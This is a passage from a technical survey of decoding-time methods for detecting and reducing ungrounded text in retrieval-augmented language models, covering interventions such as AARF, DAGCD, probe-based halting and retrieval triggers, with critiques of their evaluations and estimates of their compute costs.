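Penalizing a token affects only the final choice, so *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) intervenes inside the model instead. Each transformer layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Earlier research suggests that these networks store much of what a model learned in training, while some attention heads, called copying heads, carry over information from earlier text. *ReDeEP* argues that ungrounded text arises when the feed-forward networks contribute too much and the copied information gets lost.

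Their detector, ReDeEP, measures both:

- **Context score:** For each selected head, the program takes the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention and averages their final hidden states. The score is the cosine between this average and the hidden state of the current token.
- **Memory score:** For each selected feed-forward network, the program converts the hidden state into next-token probabilities just before and just after the network. The score is the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

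It then combines them, with positive weights a and b:

token score = a × (sum of memory scores) − b × (sum of context scores)

A high score suggests the model is relying on memory rather than the passages. Averaged over whole RAGTruth responses, the token scores gave an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama 2 7B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. These figures don't measure how well the score works on a single token, which an intervention during generation depends on.

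The intervention is called AARF, for "Add Attention Reduce FFN". If the token score is above a threshold, the program multiplies the output of the selected attention heads by a number above 1 and that of the selected feed-forward networks by a number below 1. Otherwise, the model runs normally. For RAGTruth, Sun and colleagues used 5 for the heads and 0.2 for the networks.

As a simplified example, suppose the selected heads add 0.6 to the logit of "1962" and 0.1 to that of "1926", while the selected networks add 0.5 and 1.5. If everything else is equal, "1926" has the higher total, 1.6 to 1.1. Multiplying the heads' contributions by 5 and the networks' by 0.2 changes the totals to 3.1 for "1962" (5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 0.8 for "1926" (5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.5). A real model is less predictable because changing one layer also changes the input to every later layer.

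AARF only needs the detector to identify whether something is wrong at the current step, so it does not have to compare candidate tokens. The adjusted model then produces new probabilities for all tokens, but these are not guaranteed to favor a grounded one.

Sun and colleagues took ungrounded responses from Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4o check the parts of the source that received the most attention. In 77.5% of cases, the model had attended to the information that exposed the error. This is a reason to strengthen what the attention heads pass on rather than redirect their attention.

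They also disrupted 32 copying heads with random attention scores and, separately, amplified five feed-forward networks tenfold. Both changes reduced the probability of grounded answers more than the same changes to nearby heads and networks did. This shows that the selected parts matter for grounded text, but it doesn't prove that strengthening the heads or weakening the networks would improve the output.

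### How well AARF works

To evaluate AARF, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o compare its answers with ordinary ones and pick the more truthful of each pair, given the source:

| Model and dataset | AARF better | Tie | Ordinary better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | 155 | 185 | 110 |
| Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | 160 | 178 | 112 |
| Llama 3 8B, RAGTruth | 170 | 183 | 97 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 28 | 54 | 18 |
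| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 30 | 57 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 19 | 66 | 15 |

AARF won more often than it lost in all six comparisons. The differences on RAGTruth are too large to be due to chance. On Dolly, a smaller set of summarization, question-answering and information-extraction tasks, this is clear only for Llama 2 13B.

The judging was not blind, however. The prompt labeled one answer "AARF" and the other "Baseline", and always presented the AARF answer first. Language models used as judges can be sensitive to order and labels, and "baseline" suggests the weaker method. Swapping the order and using neutral names would have been an easy check. Pairwise wins also don't measure how much AARF reduced ungrounded text, since an answer with three errors beats one with four.

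The experiment doesn't isolate the detector's contribution either, because Sun and colleagues did not compare AARF with a version that applies the same multipliers at every step or at random steps. If adjusting at every step worked just as well, the token score would be unnecessary.

For Llama 3 8B, AARF may come close to constant adjustment anyway. The threshold for this model is lower, at 0 instead of 0.4. Its RAGTruth detector uses three heads and 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward networks. If AARF adjusts the same parts, as the notation implies, it reduces nearly all of the feed-forward networks to a fifth of their normal output. Such a large change could harm fluency or reasoning, neither of which the truthfulness comparison measures.

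### Favoring the passages without a verdict

DAGCD also uses internal signals at every step, but it never judges whether a token is grounded. For each word in the passage, it computes the share of a head's attention that the word receives, compared with the rest of the passage. A small classifier, trained on only 100 examples, uses these shares from ten heads to identify the words that the model is currently drawing on. The program then raises their probabilities:

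new P = P + α × entropy × U

U is larger for words that receive more attention, and zero for any word that the classifier rejects or that is not among the ten most probable next tokens. The boost also grows with the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose "1926" has a probability of 0.45 and "1962" has 0.40. With α = 4, an entropy of 0.1 and a U of 0.5 for "1962", the boost is 0.2, which raises "1962" to 0.60, above "1926".

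*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* reports the share of answers that exactly matched the reference on seven question-answering datasets. For the base version of Mistral 7B, the average rose from 46.6% to 59.5%. The gains were much smaller for versions trained to follow instructions, which most applications use. Mistral 7B rose from 57.0% to 59.0%, and Llama 2 7B from 57.8% to 58.4%. These versions put more probability on their top choice for the next token, so the boost has less effect.

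Without a verdict, DAGCD can't reject a bad token or detect that the passages don't contain an answer. It can also reinforce a mistake. If the model is attending to 2021 revenue while answering a question about 2022, DAGCD makes the wrong figure more probable, because that figure is in the passage and the model is using it.

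## Stopping the answer or retrieving again

Sampling again or penalizing a token doesn't help when every continuation the model generates is ungrounded. The program must then withhold the whole answer, keep the part it has already accepted, or fetch new passages and let the model resume.

With SynCheck, cutting an answer off before its first low-scoring sentence raised the share of the text that was supported far more than withholding whole answers did. But a partial answer is of little use if it leaves out the one fact the user asked for. The user may also read an error before the program stops if the application displays text as the model writes it. The program can hold each sentence back until the detector has scored it, or a developer can train the model to add a correction afterwards.

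### Halting when a probe fires

Obeso and colleagues tested using their token-level probe to withhold answers on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. When the probe's score for any token exceeded a threshold, the program stopped the model and returned a reply such as "I don't know". The model had no source documents to consult, so the test measured truth rather than groundedness.

Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. As Obeso and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1, which never halts the model, it attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of them right. At a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. The pattern was similar for four other models:

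| Model | Attempted, no probe | Correct among attempted | Attempted, threshold 0.5 | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% | 27.9% | 19.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 19.7% | 2.2% | 48.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% | 18.6% | 7.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 11.3% |

The probe removed 83% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, but also 55% of its right ones. For every 1,000 questions, the model gave 212 right answers and 549 wrong ones without the probe, and 96 right and 95 wrong with it. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of right answers too large for practical use.

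A similar probe did much better on another set of short questions, TriviaQA, where it caught 95% of the wrong answers while flagging 10% of the right ones. That test was easier because the probe's training data included TriviaQA questions and because only the words that answered the question were scored. The halting rule stops on a high score for any token, so a rule that checked only the answer words might halt fewer correct answers.

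### Refusing when the passages fall short

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that adding retrieved documents made models decline fewer questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% without and 52% with them. Many of the extra answers were wrong, so an application can't rely on the model to stop by itself.

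Joren and colleagues then had a separate model judge whether the passages contained enough information for a definite answer. The best judge was right on 93% of 115 difficult examples labeled by people. But refusing to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would have discarded many correct answers, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages correctly. Some of these answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses on yes/no questions.

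Their solution used a logistic regression to combine the judgment with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and refused to answer when the resulting score fell below a chosen threshold. This raised accuracy among answered questions by up to 10% compared with using confidence alone, but made no difference for Gemma 27B on Musique, a dataset whose questions require several facts. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more appropriately.

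### How false alarms accumulate

A long answer gives the detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If each grounded sentence has a probability a of triggering one, independently of the others, then for an answer of n grounded sentences

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − a)^n

With a false-alarm rate of a = 5% per sentence, the program would halt 23% of fully grounded answers with five sentences, 54% of those with 15 and 79% of those with 30. To halt only 5% of the 15-sentence answers, a would have to be about 0.34%.

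The requirement is even stricter for a detector that scores every token. A typical RAGTruth response is about 120 tokens long, according to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026). To halt only 1% of fully grounded responses of that length, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 tokens.

In practice, false alarms are correlated. In Itkin's experiments, one detector's scores for neighboring grounded tokens had a correlation of 0.94. An answer's topic can also cause errors throughout it, for example if a detector is unreliable on unusual names. Because false alarms tend to fall in the same answers, the program halts fewer answers than it would if they were independent.

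Suppose the false-alarm rate is 21% per sentence for the fifth of answers that cover difficult topics and 1% for the rest. The average is still 5%, but the program now halts about 31% of 15-sentence answers instead of 54%. It halts 97% of the answers on difficult topics and 14% of the others. A user who mostly asks about those topics would find the system almost useless, even though it halts fewer answers overall.

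### Setting the threshold per answer

The share of grounded answers that the program halts depends on how sentence errors within an answer are correlated, so it is safer to measure that share directly. An operator could collect 200 answers that people have judged fully grounded, record the highest detector score in each (high scores mean probable errors), and choose a threshold that only ten of them exceed. The program should then halt about 5% of similar grounded answers. Long answers have more chances to produce a high score, so they may need their own threshold.

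A higher threshold also misses more errors. Another way to reduce false alarms is to require more evidence than one high score. Itkin uses CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control that keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + evidence of an error − k)

The constant k makes the total tend to fall on grounded tokens and rise on ungrounded ones, and the program raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit. If the limit is 3, one token that adds 2 will not trigger an alarm if the next few each subtract 1, but three consecutive tokens that each add 1 will. This method removes brief false alarms but not long ones. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* therefore measures the average length of a false alarm to separate passing noise from systematic errors.

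Itkin compared detectors on the RAGTruth test set at a rate of one false alarm per 100 grounded tokens. Adding the running total to one classifier shortened its average delay from 17.9 to 13.4 tokens, and the fastest detector averaged 11.5. These averages cover only the errors the detectors caught, and none caught more than 40% of the responses containing ungrounded text. This false-alarm rate is also too high for a system that stops the answer at each alarm, because the average response would trigger more than one false alarm.

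Ungrounded spans in this data average about 11 tokens, so a detector with a delay of 11.5 tokens often raises the alarm after the span has ended. The program should therefore cut back to an earlier point, such as the start of the sentence, rather than keep everything before the alarm. Itkin's detectors use text statistics, entailment scores and token probabilities, and he suggests that hidden-state probes might separate grounded from ungrounded text better.

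*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) uses a related statistical method to limit the chance of stopping before the model has written enough information. The method controls this risk over the whole answer and allows for tokens depending on one another. It does not guarantee that the information is correct.

### From low probability to internal triggers

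The program can also search for more passages instead of stopping. A retrieval trigger is a rule that determines when to do this during generation. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, FLARE. The model drafts its next sentence, and the program accepts it if every token has at least a set probability. Otherwise, the program uses the draft as a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the new passages.

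An error in the draft can lead the search to the wrong pages. If the draft says that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, the search may return pages about that university, although he attended the University of Delaware. FLARE therefore removes low-probability words from the query, or has another model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

In tests by Wu and colleagues, FLARE's signal, the lowest token probability in a sentence, was a far weaker detector than SynCheck. A token can have a low probability simply because several wordings would work equally well. The signal can also miss false facts, because models often state them with high confidence. For this reason, *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use the model's confidence. It searches when a question names something rare in the training data, or when the model links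 two names that never appear together there.

Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, added attention to the trigger:

trigger score = entropy × highest attention from any later token × content-word indicator

The indicator is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. Suppose the model writes that a museum's "grand" building opened in "1926". If "grand" has an entropy of 2.5 and the most attention it receives from any later token is 0.1, its score is 0.25. If "1926" has an entropy of 1.5 and receives at most 0.6, its score is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, only the year triggers a search. The program can compute the score only after the model has written a few more tokens, so when it flags a word, it cuts the text back to that word. It then builds the query from the earlier words that the flagged word attended to most.

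*SeaKR* (2024) instead estimates the model's uncertainty from its internal states before each reasoning step, and uses the estimate to decide whether to search. It then uses the same estimate to rank the passages it finds. This ranking could favor a passage that makes the model confident in a wrong answer.

In *DioR*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers. The first examines how evenly the words of the question influence the model, and triggers a search before the model writes anything if the model is likely to answer incorrectly. The second checks tokens during generation. To train the second classifier, they cut off Wikipedia articles at a name or other entity, had Llama 2 7B continue them, and compared the entities in the continuation with those in the original. A true continuation that mentions a different entity can therefore be labeled a hallucination.

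Su et al. and Guo et al. report better results than earlier retrieval triggers on four question-answering datasets. But these tests mainly compare final answers with reference answers, so they don't establish how much of the text is grounded. Each time FLARE and DRAGIN retrieve, they replace the old passages with new ones. The new passages may not support a sentence that the old ones did, so a detector or fact-checker needs to keep every passage the model has used.

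### Missing information and ignored information

A new search helps if the model lacks information, but not if it ignored or misread information it already had. Suppose the prompt includes a museum leaflet that gives the opening year as 1962 but doesn't list a ticket price. If the model writes "1926", another search won't help because the correct year is already in the prompt. If it invents a ticket price, a search might find the real one. A groundedness detector should give both sentences a low score, so the program can't decide whether to search again from the score alone.

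The triggers described above don't settle this either, because uncertainty can come from missing information or from a confusing passage. DioR's classifiers learned from text the model wrote without retrieved passages, so they are better suited to detecting gaps in its memory than errors in reading a document. A program could instead use SynCheck's signals separately to choose a remedy. Weak context influence suggests the model ignored the documents, while a low entailment score despite strong influence suggests it misread them.

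Which problem is more common depends on the model. *VELD-QA* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about long documents when they were given retrieved pages and when they were given exactly the pages needed. With retrieved pages, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points when the top three included all the necessary pages, but 35 to 39 points when a necessary page was missing. A further search would address most of that loss.

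Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, lost 25.9 and 19.9 points even when they had every necessary page. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Retrieving more pages would probably make this worse.

Unnecessary searches can also create errors. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) examined 240 cases where a model answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it, and concluded that the retrieved text caused the error in 73% of them. When the model received low-ranked passages on Natural Questions, 77% of the wrong answers named something from those passages.

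After an alarm, a system can choose the remedy by checking the passages it already has. Joren and colleagues' judge could do this because it needs only the question and the passages, not a correct answer. They suggest using it to decide whether to retrieve more but didn't test this. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a similar check for AI agents, in which a judge looks through the earlier context for information that an agent reports missing.

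If the context already contains the information, the program can delete the sentence and direct the model back to the relevant part. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) does this when DRAGIN's trigger fires. It selects passages from the context, hides the rest, and has the model rewrite the sentence. If the context lacks the information, the program can search for it. If the search finds nothing useful, the program can return the accepted part of the answer and tell the user what is missing.

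## What is removed, what is lost and what it costs

Llama 2 7B is the only model on which Lookback Lens Guided Decoding, FOD and LettucePrevent were all tested. On this model, Lookback Lens Guided Decoding lowered the number of faulty summaries by 18.8%, FOD lowered the share of unsupported propositions by 23% (from 39.3% to 30.3%), and the neural version of LettucePrevent lowered the number of flagged spans by 26.6%.

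Each study counted something different, on different tasks and with a different judge, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. The baselines also differ. The first two studies compared their method with greedy decoding, while the LettucePrevent result for this model is a comparison with beam search. Results also vary by model. With Mistral 7B, FOD's reduction was 13%, and neural LettucePrevent had no measurable benefit.

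### The same errors counted three ways

Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of ten propositions each. Fifty are fully supported, and the other fifty each contain three unsupported propositions. Method A deletes one unsupported proposition from every faulty summary. Method B deletes all three from ten of the faulty summaries and leaves the other 40 unchanged.

| Measure | Before | Method A | Method B |
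|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Unsupported propositions | 150 | 100 | 120 |
| Share of propositions supported | 85.0% | 89.5% | 87.6% |

Method A looks useless if we count faulty summaries, as Chuang and colleagues did on XSum, but better than method B if we count propositions. A reader who must discard any summary with an error would want B, while one who reads for the general picture might prefer A.

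Counts of flagged spans are also hard to compare, because a span can be one digit or a whole sentence, and a shorter answer has room for fewer spans. Hugging Face's article on LettucePrevent gives no response lengths, so some of the reduction it reports could come from shorter responses. The remaining measures are even harder to compare. AARF's wins against ordinary answers and Token-Guard's word overlap with a reference can't be converted into a number of errors removed.

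### How much supported text FOD gives up

Wu and colleagues report the average number of propositions in an answer and the share that are supported. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the number of supported propositions per answer. Llama's greedy answers average 9.8 propositions, of which 60.7% are supported, or about 5.9 supported and 3.9 unsupported. With full FOD, its answers average 6.3 propositions, of which 69.7% are supported, or about 4.4 supported and 1.9 unsupported. FOD therefore removes roughly two unsupported propositions and one and a half supported ones per answer.

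Shorter answers account for most of the drop in unsupported propositions. Deleting 3.5 propositions at random from each greedy answer would remove about 1.4 unsupported ones (3.5 × 0.393). Only the remaining half a proposition or so is due to FOD doing better than chance at choosing what to keep and write.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the same products for each task with Llama:

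| Task | Supported, greedy | Supported, FOD | Unsupported, greedy | Unsupported, FOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 6.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Summaries | 6.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Data-to-text | 5.9 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| FActScore biographies | 3.9 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Famous people | 7.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Swapped documents | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

FOD removes no supported propositions from summaries, and in data-to-text writing it removes 2.5 unsupported propositions and 0.4 supported ones. In question answering, probably the most common use of retrieval, it removes three quarters of the unsupported propositions but also half of the supported ones. With Mistral, the average loss and benefit are both smaller. Supported propositions fall from about 6.0 to 5.4, and unsupported ones from 3.7 to 2.7.

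All of these products are estimates, exact only if Wu and colleagues pooled all the propositions in a task before computing the percentage. If they averaged the percentages of individual answers, and long answers tend to be less well supported, the products overstate how much text is supported.

Wu and colleagues count an empty answer as zero propositions in the average but leave it out of the percentage supported. Suppose a model writes ten propositions for each of ten questions, with 80% supported on the five easy questions and 40% on the five hard ones. The overall share is 60%. If the program returns nothing for the hard questions, the share rises to 80% although no sentence has improved. The average number of propositions falls from ten to five, so the two figures are best read together.

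The fact-checker rejects many propositions that people would accept, so some of the "unsupported" text that FOD removes was probably fine, and the table understates the loss of good content. The counts also give the fact the user asked for the same weight as a passing detail.

### Judges that share the detector's training

A judge that makes mistakes doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison. Suppose a fraction p of answers contain an ungrounded statement, and the judge flags a fraction r of these and a fraction f of the good answers. Then

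reported error rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If r is 0.9 and f is 0.1, a true fall from 50% to 40% appears as a fall from 50% to 42%. So an unreliable judge with constant error rates makes a method look less effective than it is.

The reported rate can fall without any real improvement if the method leaves errors that the judge is less likely to catch. Suppose the true rate stays at 50%, but the remaining errors are subtler, so r drops to 0.7. The reported rate then falls to 40%. This is most likely when the detector and the judge tend to miss the same kinds of errors.

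Chuang and colleagues used GPT-4o with the same prompt to mark errors in the detector's training data and to grade the XSum summaries. If GPT-4o misses a certain kind of error, the detector learns to treat such text as grounded, and GPT-4o then misses the same error when grading the output. The prompt also contained the dataset's reference summary. If the reference mentions something that isn't in the article, GPT-4o might accept a summary that repeats it.

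The human check on GPT-4o is weaker than its 97% agreement suggests. The raters checked only 70 summaries, and they saw GPT-4o's verdict before deciding whether it was right, which makes agreement easier than if they had judged from scratch. On 50 answers to Natural Questions, a majority of raters accepted 47 of GPT-4o's verdicts.

However, shared labels can't fully explain the gain. The hidden-state classifiers and one of the two entailment models were trained on the same GPT-4o labels and didn't improve results on XSum. The other entailment model was trained on 731,000 examples from other datasets instead, and it did as well as the lookback detector. The score on Natural Questions, which only checks whether a correct answer appears in the text, also rose. A blind human comparison of guided and greedy summaries would still be much better evidence.

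The judge in Wu and colleagues' study is more independent. They trained SynCheck on human labels for the three RAGTruth tasks and on an entailment model's labels for biographies, then used a different system to check the final propositions. That system comes from a biography benchmark, which may be why it rejects so much of the data-to-text writing.

LettucePrevent's evaluation is the most worrying. Its judge, LettuceDetect, and its neural detector were both trained on RAGTruth, according to the *LettuceDetect* paper and the Hugging Face article. The judge also found more errors in Llama 2's output than in Mistral's, while RAGTruth's human annotators found the reverse. The Hugging Face article acknowledges that this difference may come from the judge rather than the models.

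In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested LettuceDetect against more thorough annotations. On 408 question-answering and summarization responses, LettuceDetect flagged only 23.3% of those with ungrounded text. On a larger set that also includes data-to-text writing, it flagged 54.5%. More than 90% of its flags were correct on both sets.

If the judge has low recall, a method can reduce the errors the judge detects by a much larger percentage than it reduces all errors. Suppose there are 1,000 ungrounded spans, the judge detects 300 of them, and the method prevents 80, all from those 300. The reported reduction is 27%, but the true one is 8%. Such a gap is more likely when the steering detector and the judge were trained on the same labels than when they are unrelated.

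The judge also counted 6.3 spans per Llama response, while the annotators of those 408 responses marked about 2.1. Data-to-text responses contain more errors, which explains part of the gap, but the judge may also have split long errors into several spans or flagged acceptable text.

### Problems with the human labels

The annotations that Yu and colleagues used also give reason to doubt RAGTruth's labels. The original annotators marked 86 ungrounded spans in the same 408 responses, and the new annotators marked 865. Yu and colleagues then reviewed the whole test portion and report 1.68 times more ungrounded cases than in the original labels. Detectors trained on the original labels therefore probably learned to accept some ungrounded text.

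A tenfold difference is too large to come from carelessness alone, so the second group of annotators presumably used a stricter definition of "ungrounded". Yu and colleagues had a language model flag the 1,546 cases where it disagreed with the original labels, and two of the researchers then reviewed those cases. The team was also developing a detector to test on the revised labels. This doesn't make the new labels wrong, but it means that neither set is a neutral standard.

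Changing the judge can matter more than changing the decoding method. Yu and colleagues ran their own checking procedure on the 408 responses with two language models. It found 71.8% of the faulty responses with GPT-4o mini and 98.3% with GLM-4.7, at similar precision. This difference of 26.5 percentage points is larger than the gains from Lookback Lens Guided Decoding on XSum (9.6 points) or from FOD with Llama (9.0 points).

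### Comparisons that nobody has run

The evaluations of Lookback Lens Guided Decoding and FOD lack a control that makes the same interventions at random. *DoubtLess* (2026), which aims to shorten a model's reasoning, includes a good example of such a control. In its method, a small model adjusts the logits of certain tokens at each step. The control applies adjustments of the same sizes to randomly chosen likely tokens. It changed reasoning length by 1%, compared with 31% for the real method, so the effect came from the choice of tokens.

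The same idea would work for groundedness. Lookback Lens Guided Decoding could shuffle the eight scores before picking a chunk. LettucePrevent could penalize the same number of randomly chosen candidate tokens. FOD could shuffle SynCheck's scores among the sentences it samples.

A detector could beat random choice even if it didn't need the model's internal signals. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that chooses among four sampled answers to a question. On 39 questions where the samples included both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right one 34 times, whereas random choice would average 23. A selector using only surface features, such as length and whether the answer contained a final-answer line, picked a right one 35 times.

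A simple selector for groundedness could pick the candidate with the fewest names and numbers. In the example about Beyoncé's earnings, a rule against new amounts of money would have rejected the same three candidates as the lookback detector. If such a rule did as well as the detector across a dataset, there would be little reason to read the attention weights.

A second gap is that methods are not always compared at equal computing budgets. Lookback Lens Guided Decoding generates eight times as much text as greedy decoding, its main baseline. A fairer baseline would generate eight complete summaries and use the same detector to choose one. Wu and colleagues included a baseline of this kind, and FOD outperformed it.

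The third is length, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error. Suppose each XSum summary makes four independent claims. With greedy decoding, 49% of summaries are free of errors, so each claim would have an 83.7% chance of being supported. If every summary made only three such claims, 58.6% would be free of errors, which is the score with the lookback detector. There is no evidence that the summaries became shorter or vaguer, but Chuang and colleagues report neither length nor the number of claims, so their results can't rule that out. Wu and colleagues did compare answers cut to the same number of sentences, which is a strength of their study.

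In the LettucePrevent study, Beccard ran every prompt once with the intervention and once without, so differences between prompts can't explain the result.

### Fluency and general quality

The best evidence on quality is Chuang and colleagues' MT-Bench test, where GPT-4 gave guided and greedy replies the same average score, 5.10 out of 10. The score combines helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail over 80 conversations. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about three points, the average has a standard error of about 0.3, so the test could easily miss a small loss of quality. The rating may also not be very sensitive. With a classifier that used layer 24, average faithfulness fell from 6.08 to 5.65, but average quality rose slightly, to 5.16.

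The conversations in this test contain no retrieved documents. Chuang and colleagues report nothing about the fluency or completeness of the XSum summaries or the Natural Questions answers.

Wu and colleagues do not measure fluency either. Individual sentences are probably fluent, since the model writes each one in full. They are less certain to connect smoothly, and an answer that ends early may omit a conclusion announced in its opening. The Hugging Face article on LettucePrevent also gives no fluency results.

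Blocking tokens can visibly damage the text. In *HalluCana* (2024), Li, Dayanik and colleagues use hidden states to steer a model as it writes biographies from memory. They compared the steered text with greedy output on the first three biography prompts that both methods answered, and found the steered text equally fluent except in two places. In both, the program had rejected every likely continuation and inserted a full stop mid-sentence.

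Li and colleagues note that these breaks do not significantly affect their scores. A broken sentence contains nothing to mark as false, which is a good reason not to treat factuality scores as a measure of quality. A convincing test would have people compare guided and ordinary answers of similar length, without knowing which is which, and rate readability and completeness separately from groundedness.

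### Counting the work

A simple estimate of compute starts with the number of tokens the model generates for each token the user receives. Lookback Lens Guided Decoding samples eight chunks and keeps one, so this number is eight, and a 200-token answer requires generating 1,600 tokens.

The computation FOD needs depends on which sentence fails first. Suppose an answer has eight sentences of 25 tokens each. If the first three pass and the fourth fails, the greedy stage generates four sentences. The search then has to supply the last five. It samples three sentences at its first step and six at each of the next four, which makes 27 sentences from the search and 31 overall.

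SynCheck also needs every token to go through the model a second time, without the documents. The table counts each run of one token through the model as a pass:

| Method | Sentences generated for an answer of eight | Passes per token kept |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 8 | 1 |
| Lookback Lens Guided Decoding | Equivalent of 64 | 8 |
| FOD, every sentence passes | 8 | 2 |
| FOD, fourth sentence fails | 31 | 7.8 |
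| FOD, first sentence fails | 46 | 11.5 |
| Reranking six answers with SynCheck | 48 | 12 |

By this measure, reranking used at least as much of the generating model's time as FOD, so extra generation time does not explain why FOD did better. The table leaves out the time needed to read the prompt and to run AlignScore once per sentence.

FOD could do the second run faster. SynCheck waits until a sentence is complete, so the program could put the whole sentence through the model in a single step, without the documents. Processing 25 known tokens together takes much less time than generating them one by one.

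LettucePrevent generates no extra answers, but it runs a detector at each step that it doesn't skip. The neural detector has 68 million parameters, about 1% as many as Llama 2 7B, but it can still need more computation per step because it may have to process the source again, while the language model processes only one new token. For an 800-token source, the detector needs about 54 billion multiplications, compared with 7 billion for one token in the language model. A version that stored the detector's earlier results could avoid most of this work.

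### Measured times

| Method | Model | Time per example |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens Guided Decoding | Llama 2 7B | 20–30 seconds |
| Lookback Lens Guided Decoding | Llama 2 13B | 40–60 seconds |
| FOD | 7B models | About 30 seconds on two graphics processors |
| LettucePrevent, number rule | Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B | 0.5–0.7 seconds extra (5–9%) |
| LettucePrevent, neural detector | Qwen2.5 14B | 7.7 seconds extra (102%) |
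| LettucePrevent, neural detector | Mistral 7B | 10.6 seconds extra (144%) |
| LettucePrevent, neural detector | Llama 2 7B | 72 seconds extra (742%) |

Neither Chuang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues give a time for greedy decoding on the same machines, so we can't calculate their overhead. The figure for LettucePrevent with Llama is large because of the skip threshold, as the detector ran at every step only for this model. The time also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds and a worst case of 251 seconds. Llama was also the only model for which the detector clearly reduced errors.

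Methods without a detector are usually faster than those with one. *SFAD* (2026) measured context-aware decoding and two related methods at 0.52 to 0.82 times normal speed. SFAD's own method builds on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together. It ran at 2.48 times normal speed and had the highest faithfulness score in a comparison that used 200 test examples and an automatic judge called MiniCheck.

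Reading attention weights can add a little time or a lot, depending on what the program does with them. *Spotlight and Shadow* (2026) describes a method for models that answer questions about images. The method uses attention to choose layers, then compares their predictions. The paper reports that each token took about 31 to 35% longer than normal, mostly because the hidden states of extra layers had to be converted into predictions. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) compares several ways of favoring the supplied context. A fixed boost took 1.38 seconds per news summary, while a version that used attention to score individual tokens at every step took 10.39 seconds.

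Users may also notice pauses in the output more than the total time. With Lookback Lens Guided Decoding, the program can display each chunk immediately after picking it. During FOD's search, the two beams may contain different sentences and the leading beam can change, so the program can safely display only the text they share. A user could see the first few sentences quickly and then wait until the entire rest of the answer is ready.

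### Batching, caching and early rejection

Generating eight candidates can take less than eight times as long as generating one. To produce a token, a graphics processor has to read all of the model's weights from memory, about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. If it extends all eight candidates together, which is called batching, it reads the weights once to add a token to each of them.

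The A6000, one of the processors that Chuang and colleagues used, can read about 768 gigabytes per second, so each step takes at least 18 milliseconds whether there is one candidate or eight. For an answer of 256 tokens, the maximum in their experiments, the minimum is roughly 5 seconds. They measured 20 to 30 seconds, so a better implementation could probably be considerably faster.

Batching reduces the user's wait more than the operator's cost. A busy server already batches requests from many users, so eight candidates for one user take up places that other users' requests could fill. Similarly, Wu and colleagues remark that FOD with six sampled sentences could match the delay of context-aware decoding by using six graphics processors, but the operator would have to pay for all six.

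Prefix caching avoids processing the same text repeatedly. The program stores the model's intermediate results for the documents and the accepted text, and every candidate starts from this stored copy. Without it, a 200-token answer in chunks of eight would require processing the prompt 200 times, once per candidate. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is 200,000 tokens instead of 1,000. To backtrack, the program only has to discard the stored results for the deleted text. FOD needs a second cache for the run without documents.

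Caching helps much less with an entailment model that reads the documents and a sentence together, because what the model computes for the documents depends on the sentence. It has to process the documents again for every candidate sentence. A detector that uses the generating model's own internal signals avoids this repeated processing, which is its main computational advantage.

The program can also stop generating weak candidates early. If it scores eight candidates after four tokens and drops the worst four, it generates 48 tokens per chunk instead of 64, or 25% fewer. But it would lose some good chunks, because a score based on four tokens is noisier and, for the lookback detector, the first of those four steps is identical for all candidates.

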